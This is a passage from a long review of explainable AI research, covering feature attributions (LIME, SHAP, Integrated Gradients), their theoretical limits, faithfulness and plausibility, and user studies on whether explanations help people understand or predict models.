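# What explainable AI is for: understanding a system, predicting it, or deciding with it

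## What explanations of AI systems are and what they are asked to do

Explainable AI is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to tell people why an AI system produced a particular output. These systems are mostly models, which are programs that have learned from past examples how to turn an input, such as a loan application or an X-ray image, into an output, such as "approve" or "tumour". Researchers call the output a prediction when it is a guess about something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay. Many of the most capable models are neural networks, which pass the input through a very large number of learned numerical weights, and nobody can read reasons directly off those weights. In this field, an explanation is information about why the model gave its output, which a person sees in addition to the output.

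Take a bank whose model refuses a loan to an applicant earning 55,000 a year. A feature attribution would give each part of the application a score for its contribution to the refusal: a large one for income, perhaps, and nearly zero for age. (With images, the scores usually appear as a heat map over the picture.) A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the result, for example that the model would have approved the same person at 60,000. The bank could also show similar examples, such as earlier applicants with incomes in the fifties whom the model refused too. If the model is simple enough, people can just look at its rules, or at its coefficients, the weights that a formula puts on each input. Or the explanation can be ordinary text. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe a system that turns the activity of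 artificial neurons into sentences such as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". (DARPA is the research agency of the US Department of Defense.)

### What people want to know

People who ask for an explanation usually have a use for it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists ten questions that prompt users to seek an explanation, and three of them correspond to the aims that most of the field pursues. Someone who asks "What did it just do?" wants to know how the model reached a prediction. Someone who asks "What will it do next?" wants to be able to predict the model. Someone who asks "What do I do if it gets it wrong?" needs to decide whether to follow the output, override it, contest it or repair the model. Much of the dispute in explainable AI is about whether one good explanation can serve all three aims.

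In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) reviewed 32 papers that had tested explanations on people. They found that every quantitative measure of understanding in those papers corresponded to one of three concepts: the task boundary, the model boundary or model error.

Suppose that borrowers with an income of 50 or more (in thousands a year) repay their loans and those below 50 do not. This is the task boundary, the true rule that separates inputs by their correct label. The loan model approves only borrowers with an income of 60 or more. This is the model boundary, the rule the model applies. Model error is the set of inputs on which the two rules disagree, here the borrowers with incomes of at least 50 but below 60, whom the model wrongly refuses.

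In symbols, Chen and colleagues write f for the function that takes an input X to its correct label, g for the function that takes X to the model's output, and z for the error:

z(X) = 1 if f(X) ≠ g(X), and 0 otherwise.

For the applicant earning 55, f gives "repays", g gives "refuse", and z is 1. A person has their own version of each of these three functions, which may be accurate or inaccurate. Researchers can measure the person's understanding by asking them to guess the functions' outputs and counting how many guesses match the actual outputs.

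A loan officer who is told that the model approves at 60 or more can predict its every output, so their grasp of g is perfect. The officer knows that the model will refuse the applicant earning 55, but the rule doesn't show that this refusal is a mistake. To see that, the officer needs to know the correct cutoff of 50, which has to come from another source, such as years of watching who pays loans back. Chen and colleagues proved a general version of this point.

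When there are only two possible labels and a person can see the model's output, spotting the model's errors and deciding well are the same skill. A loan officer who knows that the model wrongly rejected a borrower also knows that the borrower would repay. Experiments on whether people can catch a model's mistakes therefore often use the same task as experiments on whether they make better decisions.

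The three concepts do not correspond exactly to the three aims. Chen and colleagues count knowing which features mattered to a model as partial knowledge of the model boundary, so how the model reached an output and what it will do next both fall under g. But g specifies only which output goes with which input, not how the model produces it. A program that looks up each income in a long table and a program that compares the income with 60 could have the same boundary, and explaining how they work would still take two different accounts.

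According to Chen and colleagues, decision-makers such as doctors, judges and loan officers mainly want to get the task boundary right, because their job is to reach the correct answer. Among the people affected by these decisions, a patient also cares mostly about the correct answer, but a defendant or loan applicant may care more about the rule the model applied, and above all about whether the model erred, since they may want to appeal. Developers look for errors so they can change the model boundary. Auditors check whether the boundary and the errors comply with the law. An explanation that suits an auditor may therefore be of little use to a loan officer using the same model.

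### Mental models

An explanation has to work through a person's existing mental model of the system, which is the picture they use to anticipate what it will do. The term comes from cognitive science. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, trace the idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than events unfold, so that the results can guide action. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears that forecasts the tides although it looks nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea. Johnson-Laird's theory came more than 25 years later and began as an account of how people understand discourse. It holds that a mental model shares, as far as possible, the structure of the situation it represents.

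In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), Donald Norman applied the idea of mental models to people using machines. He took the purpose of a mental model to be understanding and anticipating how a system behaves. To serve that purpose, the model has to be functional, but it "need not be technically accurate", and usually it is not. Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators. They pressed the clear key before each problem, often several times, even on machines that did not need clearing. They understood the machines poorly, but the habit was sensible because one rule that worked on every calculator spared them from remembering which ones needed clearing.

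A person's mental model of a system can be wrong and still be useful to them. The loan officer, by contrast, understands the AI model perfectly but cannot tell when to overrule it.

In explainable AI, the term "mental model" has kept roughly Norman's sense. Hoffman and colleagues define it as basically a user's understanding of the AI system. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) say that a good mental model lets a person understand the system's behaviour and a very good one lets them predict it.

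### From printed rules to DARPA's hypothesis

Programs that explain themselves are much older than today's neural networks. Stanford researchers developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections. It was an expert system, meaning that it reasoned with if-then rules, which its builders had collected from specialists. During a consultation, MYCIN would ask whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. If the physician typed WHY, the program printed the rule it was trying to apply. Under this rule, an infection caught outside the hospital, combined with the stain, shape and oxygen use already recorded for the organism, would be strong evidence for one family of bacteria. Typing WHY again showed the larger goal that the rule served, and HOW showed the grounds for an earlier conclusion. Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that where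 the rules show well enough why the program acted, "an explanation can simply entail printing each rule".

MYCIN's explanation facility started as a debugging aid. In the retrospective *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team recalled that Edward Shortliffe had added a command to display the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that an English translation of the rule would partly justify the program's question to a physician. They eventually wanted explanations for five reasons: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Persuasion fits a little less well with the others, since an explanation can persuade a physician to accept bad advice as well as good.

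The team also acknowledged that printed rules left out the medical mechanisms behind their conclusions, a serious gap for students, and that a simple question from a user could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user already knew. But the rules MYCIN showed users were the ones it was using, an advantage that many later explanations lack.

A neural network has no such rule to print. DARPA planned a programme to make opaque systems explainable, and in August 2016 its programme manager, David Gunning, briefed prospective contractors. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) listed the questions a user of an opaque system would have, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" The programme began in May 2017. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth, which included Hoffman and colleagues, studied the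 psychology of explanation.

The programme worked from the idea that explanations improve the user's mental model, and that a better mental model improves the user's performance with the system and makes their trust in it more appropriate. Papers by DARPA's researchers vary in how firmly they state this. Hoffman and colleagues introduce both claims with the words "by hypothesis". *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review from the programme, says that explanations "should induce better mental models and performance". In Gunning and Aha's diagram, an arrow marked "improves" runs from the user's mental model to task performance, but they write that the mental model and the system's recommendations "may enable, or decrease" that performance.

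The cautious reading fits how the programme set up its tests. Gunning's 2016 briefing already listed mental models and task performance as separate measures, and there would have been little point in measuring both if researchers could infer one from the other. The evaluation plan also called for comparing people who got full explanations with people who got partial ones or none.

The chain was therefore a working hypothesis, and others besides DARPA held similar ones. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, described the wider field's "running hypothesis" as the belief that more explainable systems would help users to understand them and therefore to trust them. Others have since stated such links as fact. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, states that "better mental models lead to higher task performance",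 citing a single 2019 study. Yet *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) had already cited studies on both sides, while concluding that mental models and performance are on the whole correlated. Even a strong correlation would not show that improving someone's mental model with an explanation improves their results, because the people who understand a system well may also be the people who are good at the task.

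Experiments within the programme have had mixed results. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a study in which participants played a custom StarCraft 2 game alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the helper after receiving explanations of it. The explanations improved participants' mental models of the helper and their joint performance with it, and the researchers found no significant improvement without explanations. The chain predicts this result, but the researchers had deliberately chosen a helper whose strengths and weaknesses determined when it was useful, so knowledge of the helper was bound to be useful. The improvement in both measures also does not prove that one caused the other.

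Anderson and colleagues studied 124 participants using a simple strategy game. Participants saw maps of the parts of the game that most influenced the AI player, bars that broke down the rewards it expected, both, or neither. Only the group with both kinds of explanation had significantly better mental-model scores, which measured how well participants could describe the system, than the group with none. But in some situations that same group was worse than all the others at predicting the AI player's next action, a problem that arises before anyone uses the system to make a decision.

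### Three levels of evaluation

How much we can learn about the chain from an experiment depends on what its participants do. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by how close they are to real use, on the principle that a test should match the claim it supports.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing the real task. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), an overview of the field, gives an example in which doctors make diagnoses with a system's help and researchers compare their performance with a reasonable baseline. Such studies take experts' time and are hard to design well.

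Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simpler task. In a review of AI-assisted decision-making, *Explain To Decide* (2023) lists the usual examples, including forward simulation, where a person predicts the model's output on a given input, and counterfactual simulation, where they predict what the model would do if the input changed.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher chooses a formal proxy for interpretability, such as the number of conditions in a rule, and computes it instead of running an experiment on people. This suits early-stage methods and cases where such an experiment would raise ethical problems.

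Tests that are easier to run are useful only if what they measure leads to better understanding or better decisions. Counting the conditions in a rule is informative if people understand short rules better. A high score on a simulation test, which checks whether people can predict the model's output, matters to a bank if officers who can predict the model also make better lending decisions. In the loan example, predicting the model doesn't improve their decisions. An officer who has learned that the model approves incomes of "60 or more" answers every simulation question correctly but still has no reason to overrule the model when it refuses the applicant earning 55.

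## Explaining how a system reached a prediction

When a model refuses a loan, an explanation method can condense the model's computation into a summary short enough for a loan officer to read, such as a score for each part of the application. The officer then uses the summary to form a belief about why the model refused. That belief may be wrong because the summary misrepresents the computation or because the officer misreads an accurate summary.

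### How LIME and Shapley values summarise a prediction

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a prediction using the model's outputs on similar inputs, without examining the model's internals. To explain why the applicant earning 55,000 was refused, it generates many variants of the application, with different incomes, ages and so on, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the outputs, with variants closer to the original application counting for more. The formula's coefficients are the feature attributions.

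In symbols, if g is the model, LIME looks for the simple formula h that minimises

Σ w(x′) · (g(x′) − h(x′))² + C(h).

The sum is over the variants x′. The weight w(x′) is larger for variants closer to the original, and C(h) penalizes complicated formulas.

The result depends on which variants LIME counts as close. If it gives much weight only to variants with incomes between 53 and 57 (in thousands), the loan model refuses all of them because they fall below its cutoff of 60, and LIME gives income a score near zero. If incomes up to 65 count as well, the model approves some of the variants and income gets a high score. Both formulas fit the model in the region they cover, but an applicant who saw the near-zero score might conclude that income had nothing to do with the refusal.

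Shapley values come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings when each member's contribution depends on who else is on the team. In explainable AI, the team members are the input's features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for that input and its output for a baseline input chosen for comparison.

SHAP, a widely used framework that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, applies this idea, usually starting from the average output over a set of past cases. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) used SHAP to explain predictions of whether borrowers would default. The average risk in the data was 32%, and having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

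To calculate a Shapley value, start with every feature at its baseline value. Switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and note how much the output changes at each switch. The change can depend on the order of the switches, so the Shapley value of feature i is its average over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in output when feature i is added to S. Ten features make 1,024 sets, so for models with more features the software often estimates the Shapley values instead of computing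 them exactly.

### Two models with the same attributions

One model adds its two features, x1 + x2, and another doubles their product, 2·x1·x2. For both, the baseline is (0,0) and the input is (1,1). The Shapley formula uses the following outputs.

| Features at their actual value | Output of x1 + x2 | Output of 2·x1·x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 0 |
| x2 only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

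In the adding model, switching x1 from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output whether x1 is switched before or after x2, so its Shapley value is 1. In the multiplying model, switching x1 adds nothing if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so the average is again 1. The same holds for x2, so each feature has an attribution of 1 in both models, and both models output 2.

If x1 falls back to 0 while x2 stays at 1, the adding model outputs 1 and the multiplying model outputs 0. Interpreting the attribution of 1 as "without x1, the output would be 1 lower" is therefore right for the adding model but wrong for the multiplying one, whose output drops by 2. Both attributions are still correct, because each divides an output of 2 evenly between two features that contributed equally. A correct attribution of one prediction doesn't determine what the model outputs for other inputs.

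Integrated Gradients, another popular method, would not help here. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the effect of each feature along the way. In the multiplying model, the slope with respect to x1 rises steadily from 0 to 2 along this line and averages 1, so the attribution is again 1. The slope at the input, however, differs between the models. It is 1 in the adding model and 2 in the multiplying one.

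### What attributions cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result, which covers every complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

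Suppose a user wants to know whether raising an applicant's income a little would raise or lower the model's score, and has only the attributions to go on. The user adopts some rule, such as "if the attribution is positive, conclude that the score would rise". Bilodeau and colleagues measure any such rule by two numbers. Specificity is the probability that the user correctly concludes "rise", in the worst case among the models where the score does rise. Sensitivity is the probability that the user correctly concludes "fall", in the worst case among the models where it falls. They proved that for every rule

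specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 on both. This reaches the limit, so no rule based on the attributions alone can guarantee a better result.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the model class is rich enough that, whatever a model does near the input, its behaviour further away can be different and piecewise linear. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. Linear models do not, and most attribution methods correctly identify what a linear model does.

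An example with a single feature shows why distance from the input matters. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. The first model outputs the feature's value. The second model's output rises to 2 when the feature is 0.5, then falls, passing through 1 at the input. Both models go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any complete method has to give the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But raising the feature slightly above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Changing a model's behaviour far from the input can produce any attribution without affecting its behaviour near the input.

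A positive attribution therefore does not necessarily mean that increasing the feature will increase the output, and an attribution of zero does not necessarily mean that the feature makes no difference. People do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

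A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often attributions mislead people about ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that even for a family of simple curves, with a suitable baseline, the attribution's sign gives the wrong direction for the slope in between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained neural networks on eight standard table and image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing at finding which direction to change a feature and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to it. LIME and plain slopes could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

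Attributions still have some value under the theorem because they correctly divide up the output, but the theorem limits what a user can infer from them without knowing more about the model. Someone who knows that the model is linear can infer much more. A more direct way to find out what would happen if the applicant earned more is to change the income and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated querying once the user has a definite question.

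### Faithfulness and plausibility

A summary can be accurate without being convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg urged researchers to distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it.

A model might detect disease on X-rays by picking up a watermark that one hospital prints on its images. A heat map that highlights the watermark would be faithful, but a radiologist would find it absurd as a reason for a diagnosis. The radiologist would be more convinced by a heat map that highlights a shadow on the lung, even though the model didn't use the shadow. An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model works and plausible if it matches what the reader expects, so it can be both only when the model works the way the reader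 expects.

Researchers who ask radiologists which heat map looks better are measuring plausibility, because the radiologists cannot see the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argued against using people's judgements of an explanation as evidence that it is faithful. This problem particularly affects self-explanations, because language models write them fluently whatever they computed. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can also lead people to trust a model they shouldn't.

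Jacovi and Goldberg also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any summary of a large model loses something. The practical question is then which losses do the most harm.

### Soundness and completeness

An explanation of a system can be wrong in what it says or leave things out. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) define soundness as how truthful an explanation is and completeness as how much of the system it covers. They varied the two separately to see how each affected people's mental models of the system.

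Researchers built a music recommender from the listening habits of about 200,000 people. For each participant, it found 15 listeners with similar tastes and used them to choose artists. A set of 100 decision trees then voted on which songs to play. Seventeen participants without a computer science background each listened to up to eight recommended songs. They had explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the system had picked it.

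The most sound explanation of a song showed a sample of the decision trees that had voted on it. A less sound version replaced the 100 trees with a single tree that imitated them, and the least sound used a single feature, such as how danceable the song was. To vary completeness, the researchers showed 5, 10 or 15 of the similar listeners, and gave some participants the system's degree of certainty and a flow chart of the whole process. One group got high soundness and high completeness, one got medium levels of both, and the other two each got one high and one low.

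The researchers scored each participant's mental model from 0 to 10, based on the number of correct statements about the system minus the number of incorrect ones. The highest score was 8.4. Three of the four best scores came from the group whose explanations had high soundness and high completeness, and most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the full explanations to overload people and the medium ones to work best.

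Completeness seems to have helped most. Participants in the two groups with highly complete explanations named an average of 5.5 features that the system used and 4.6 that it did not, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 in the other groups. The flow chart may have been particularly useful. Half of the participants who referred to it described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet.

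High soundness alone had no such benefit. Participants who saw the real decision trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more details about twice as often as the others (7.0 remarks per person compared with 3.3) and looked at the flow chart less. The group with sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst mental models in the study.

Trust followed a different pattern. Participants rated whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important, and the three lowest ratings came from the group with complete but unsound explanations. One participant in this group could not understand why the sheets repeatedly focused on loudness and left out energy and everything else. The group had the second-best mental models on average, so they learned a fair amount from explanations they didn't believe. Most participants with sound and complete explanations trusted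 them highly.

Each group had only four or five people, so these results are suggestive at best. The study also had no group with low levels of both properties, and Kulesza and colleagues described it as qualitative. Still, the study counts against the common assumption that a simpler explanation is always easier to learn from.

### What readers add

All 17 participants assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although they had a complete list of the features it used. Readers fill gaps in an explanation with their own guesses, even when the explanation is perfectly faithful.

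In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested this on 200 people. They used models simple enough that the explanations were certain to be faithful, so any error had to come from the reader. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, readers cannot judge from a chart of how important each feature is to a model that predicts diabetes risk whether a higher insulin level would raise the risk, because the chart does not show the direction of each feature's effect.

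With the importance chart, 68% of participants correctly judged the statement that could be judged from the chart. Far fewer recognised when an explanation did not give enough information to judge a statement. Even with counterfactual explanations, where they did best, only 39% answered "cannot infer", compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three options. Participants who read too much into the importance chart were also more confident in their answers than those who recognised its limits.

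For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine learning training about a model that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. All nine correctly read from a SHAP chart which features had mattered most and whether each had pushed the score up or down. But four also took the chart to show what would happen if a feature changed, an inference that Bilodeau and colleagues had earlier proved unsafe. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and the applicant should increase them.

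Giving people more explanations did not reliably solve the problem. The researchers gave participants a dashboard with three kinds of explanation that together could answer every question. Many relied on the one they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already believed. Talking to a chatbot that supplied further explanations often did not correct the misreading either, because the chatbot never explained why their inference had failed. The researchers then built a version that first points out which inferences the current explanation cannot support, then offers an explanation that can support them. In an online study with 316 people, this version significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported inferences.

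### Feeling that one understands

If people are confident when they misread an explanation, their own ratings of how well they understand a model may be a poor measure of their understanding, yet many studies rely on them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), 128 people looked at seven charts and heat maps that explained a model's behaviour, both with and without an interpretation written by a language model. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 without the text to 3.96 with it. Trust in the model's predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01, and nearly all of this rise was associated with the rise in perceived understanding.

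The experiment did not test whether people understood the models better. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have helped people understand, or may only have sounded logical enough to make them think they did. Some of the text also amounted to a recommendation. The text beside a heat map of a circuit board mentioned that such maps had helped inspectors catch 93% of defects instead of 82%. That would be a reason to trust the system even for someone who had learned nothing about how it works. This scenario had one of the two largest increases in trust.

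Chromik and colleagues compared people's ratings with a test. In the larger of their two studies, 107 online participants first saw only the model's predictions of default risk for a set of loan requests. They rated their understanding at 4.33 on average on a seven-point scale, where 4 stood for knowing the relative importance of the features. After they explored the SHAP explanations, the average rose to 4.75. They then answered eight questions about what the model would predict and got an average of 2.66 right, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

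Taking the test hardly changed their confidence, which still averaged 4.63 afterwards. When the researchers showed them their results, it fell to 3.64, lower than before they had seen any explanation. The 40 people in a supervised version of the study spent much longer on the tasks but did only slightly better, averaging 2.85 correct answers.

Chromik and colleagues attribute this to the illusion of explanatory depth, a well-documented tendency for people to overrate their understanding of how complex things work until it is tested. Their study cannot show whether the SHAP explanations improved actual understanding, because everyone who took the test had seen them. The test was also demanding, since the explanations covered individual loan requests and participants had to work out the model's general behaviour themselves. But people who had just rated their understanding above the middle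 of the scale predicted the model's behaviour only slightly better than chance.

Research on counterfactual explanations shows a similar split. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) observe that people seem to consistently rate these explanations favourably, while objective tests have found an improvement in some studies and none in others. In their own experiment, 236 people saw an AI system's estimates of house prices with one of three types of explanation or none. None of the explanations made participants significantly better at later guessing the system's estimates.

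## Helping people predict what a system will do

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's outputs. Researchers measure it with forward simulation, where the person predicts the output for a given input, and counterfactual simulation, where the person sees the output for one input and predicts the output for a changed version of that input. For example, a loan officer who knows that the model refused someone earning 55,000 might have to predict whether it would approve the same person at 62,000. Some researchers instead ask the person to find a change to the input that would produce a different output.

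People can often predict a model fairly well just from watching it, so a high score doesn't show that an explanation helped. The usual measure is therefore a difference:

effect = P(p₁(X) = g(X)) − P(p₀(X) = g(X))

As before, g(X) is the model's output for the input X. p₁(X) is the guess of someone who has seen examples with explanations, and p₀(X) is the guess of someone who has seen the same examples without them. If officers guess 70% of the outputs correctly without explanations and 78% with them, the effect of the explanations is 8 percentage points.

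### How to run the test

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested forward simulation in two rounds. Participants first study 16 examples, each with its correct label and the model's output but no explanation. They then predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, which gives the baseline. In the second round, they study the same 16 examples with explanations added and predict the outputs for the same new inputs again. Since nothing else changes between rounds, Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations.

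The test inputs come without explanations, because an explanation of an output can reveal the output. The LIME explanations in this experiment included the model's predicted probability. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) describe a hypothetical attribution that encodes only the model's answer. Anyone who saw it during the test would get a perfect score without learning anything about how the model works.

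In counterfactual simulation, a person can see the explanation while predicting what the system will do with a changed input. The explanation is about the original input, so the person still has to work out what it implies for the changed one.

Hiding the explanations makes forward simulation partly a test of memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. Colin and colleagues let people look back at the training examples during the test, and *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) alternated training with testing. Other studies use language models instead of people to make the guesses, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that these models can bypass the explanation.

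### Solving the task instead of predicting the model

The main confound in these tests is that a person can often guess the model's output by working out the correct answer. Suppose a model approves loans for applicants with incomes of at least 60 (in thousands), but applicants with incomes of at least 50 would repay. A loan officer who knows only who would repay will still correctly predict the model's decisions for applicants with incomes of 30, 40, 70 and 80. Only a test that includes applicants between 50 and 60, whom the model wrongly refuses, can show that the officer doesn't know the model's rule.

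If a model is right on 90% of the test items, a person who always predicts the correct answer will match the model 90% of the time. An explanation could therefore raise people's prediction scores by helping them with the task, for example by drawing their attention to the bird in a photograph. If the model is wrong on half of the items and there are two possible outputs, always predicting the correct answer will match the model only 50% of the time, no better than chance.

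Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs for each of the two classes. In their counterfactual test, half of the changes flipped the model's output. Scores on such a balanced test don't show how often people would predict the model correctly in ordinary use, where errors are rarer.

Scoring also has to separate predicting the model's output from doing the task correctly. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of bird classification, counts an answer as a successful simulation if it matches the class the model predicted, even when the model has misidentified the bird. It separately records whether the participant identified the bird correctly.

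Another solution is to use a task in which participants have no idea what the correct answer is, such as sorting mushrooms into "Type 1" and "Type 2".

Doing a system's task yourself is a useful way to predict it if you only want to anticipate what it will do. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 participants a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, with no information about the algorithm. Participants then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. They did best when the algorithm followed a concept that they recognised, could hold in mind as a single idea and applied in the same way themselves. Some of these algorithms used large language models. When any of the three conditions failed, accuracy was close to chance, even for algorithms that just counted certain terms. Because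 people can predict a complex model without an explanation if its judgements match their own, experiments on explanations need a baseline where participants receive none.

### The early controlled studies

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions. One neural network judged whether film reviews were positive, and another judged from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers compared five kinds of explanation:

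- LIME's feature scores
- Anchor, which gives a rule that is enough to make the model's output very likely
- a series of small edits that ends by flipping the output
- a similar past case, which they called a prototype
- a composite of all four

Before seeing any explanations, participants averaged about 70% on forward simulation and 63% on counterfactual simulation. LIME raised accuracy on the personal data by 11.3 points, give or take about 9 points (95% confidence interval). Prototypes raised accuracy on counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points, with a similar margin. No other effect was statistically significant, and the composite did not clearly help on either dataset.

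Even the two positive results call for some caution, because Hase and Bansal reported 20 overlapping estimates and chance alone would make about one in 20 statistically significant. The margins of error were also wide enough to hide moderate benefits from the other methods.

In one of their failures, the model rated a review positive, and Anchor gave a single word, "bittersweet", as sufficient for that output. The changed version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule did not cover reviews without "bittersweet", so it did not help participants predict that the output would turn negative. Across the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were correct.

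Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions.

Colin and colleagues objected that everyone in that experiment saw the examples first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for some of the improvement. They instead assigned different people to each condition. They recruited 1,150 participants online and later screened some out. Each person went through three rounds of five training images and seven test images. Depending on the condition, the training images came with heat maps from one of six attribution methods, a control map that ignored the model, or no map. The test images had no heat maps in any condition.

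They measured the benefit as accuracy after training with explanations divided by accuracy after training without them, so 1 means no benefit. The same gain in percentage points gives a higher ratio when the baseline is lower. An improvement from 50% to 60% gives 1.2, while one from 80% to 90% gives about 1.13.

The first task used a model that was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In the last round, people trained with heat maps from a method called Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84.1% of the model's outputs, compared with 62.9% for people without heat maps. Over all three rounds, their accuracy was 1.34 times that of people without heat maps. On the second task, classifying leaves from two plant families, the best methods raised accuracy to 1.13 times the level without explanations. On the third task, people predicted whether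 a model would label an image as a kit fox or a red fox. The model was wrong on half of the images, and none of the six methods helped people predict its labels.

Heat maps that scored higher on a standard computational measure of faithfulness were not more useful. Colin and colleagues found that usefulness was better explained by how similar the highlighted regions looked across the two classes. A heat map shows which part of an image the model used, but not which feature of that part mattered. Highlighted snow is easy to interpret, but a highlighted ear could matter for its shape, width or colour. The correlation between similarity and usefulness was strong, but it rests on only three tasks.

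### Faithfulness under controlled conditions

The six methods also differed in appearance and complexity, so that comparison could not isolate the effect of faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied faithfulness directly. They generated artificial line charts and a simulated AI that sorted them into Class A or Class B using one stretch of each line. Participants had no outside knowledge to draw on. The 200 participants were split into groups whose highlights overlapped with the stretch the AI used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The highlights stayed visible during the test, but they marked only a location, so participants still had to work out the class.

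Participants predicted the AI less accurately when the highlights were 70% or 55% faithful than when they were 100% faithful, with no further drop between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Less faithful highlights reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with perfectly faithful highlights, only some participants predicted the AI well above chance.

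When the researchers asked what pattern the AI was using, some of the successful participants described the wrong one. Their mental models were inaccurate but good enough to act on, like those of Norman's calculator users. A high simulation score is therefore weak evidence that someone knows how the system reached its outputs.

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested how well 335 people could predict a model's output on tables of data, with and without explanations in view. Some had trained with signed feature scores, some with scores that showed only importance, and some with no explanations. With no explanation in view, people who had trained with either kind of score predicted the model significantly better than those who had trained without explanations. This is better evidence of learning than their results with signed scores on screen, because people can read the answer off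 those scores. In a preliminary study, everyone who saw signed scores ended up doing this by judging which side's bars were larger overall.

### Rules or weights

*Rules or Weights?* (2026), by the same three researchers, examines how the form of an explanation affects reasoning. The weights are the coefficients of a weighted sum. The rules form a decision tree, a series of threshold questions such as whether a wine's alcohol content is above 11. The sum and the tree were both simplified imitations of a neural network, and the researchers chose test cases so that each matched the network 90% of the time.

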